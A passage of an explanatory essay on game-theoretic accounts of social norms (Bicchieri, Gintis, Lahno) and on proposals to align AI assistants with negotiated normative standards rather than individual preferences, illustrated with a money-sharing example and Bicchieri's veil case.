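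The replies also don't show people's reasons. Bicchieri distinguishes people who follow a norm because they fear punishment, want to please others, or think the others' expectations are reasonable. All three groups may have a k of 2 and behave alike as long as somebody is watching, but only the third accepts that others may rightly reproach them. Lahno (2016) surveys the theories of Gintis and Bicchieri in *Norms as Equilibria* and concludes that a pure rational-choice theory can't, even in principle, fully explain what makes a norm normative or why it motivates people.

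The dispute about the right formal model has continued. Gintis agrees with Bicchieri that norms generally turn conflicts of interest into coordination problems, but not that they always do. Bicchieri (2010) replies to him and other commentators in *Norms, preferences, and conditional behavior*, including on how game theory should represent norms. For an observer, the choice of model matters less than whether the model separates the norm, the person's sensitivity to it and her expectations.

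### Standards instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply the same argument to what AI systems should aim at. They criticize the common assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying preferences as well as possible, and that AI systems should align with the preferences of one or more people. They propose that AI systems should instead meet normative standards suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards.

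If an assistant divided the 10 for Dana after learning w = 2 from her choices, it would give away her money in places where nobody expects her to share, and she would be annoyed. An assistant that had learned her k and the local norm would do better, but it might also help her keep everything wherever she could get away with it. A standard for assistants could forbid that, for example by requiring honesty toward Eli whatever Dana prefers.

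Preferences would still partly decide such standards, because the people negotiating them would presumably want different things and negotiate on that basis. But once they have agreed on a standard, the assistant has to meet it even when its current user would rather it didn't, just as people are expected to follow norms when someone they are dealing with would rather they didn't.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), by Leibo and others, also starts from a social standard. The paper credits Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who worked on the study of silly rules, with a critical part in most of its ideas. Whether a joke is appropriate depends on the occasion and the audience, so a list of the jokes one person likes would not show which jokes are appropriate.

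Observation can supply only part of what such proposals need. A program that watched women wear the veil and saw how others treated those who did not would correctly infer that a norm exists. If most of the women privately disliked the norm, as in Bicchieri's example, they might well drop it in a negotiation where they could speak freely. The program could not learn of their dislike from their conduct, because each woman's compliance looks the same whether she supports the norm or only believes that everyone else does.
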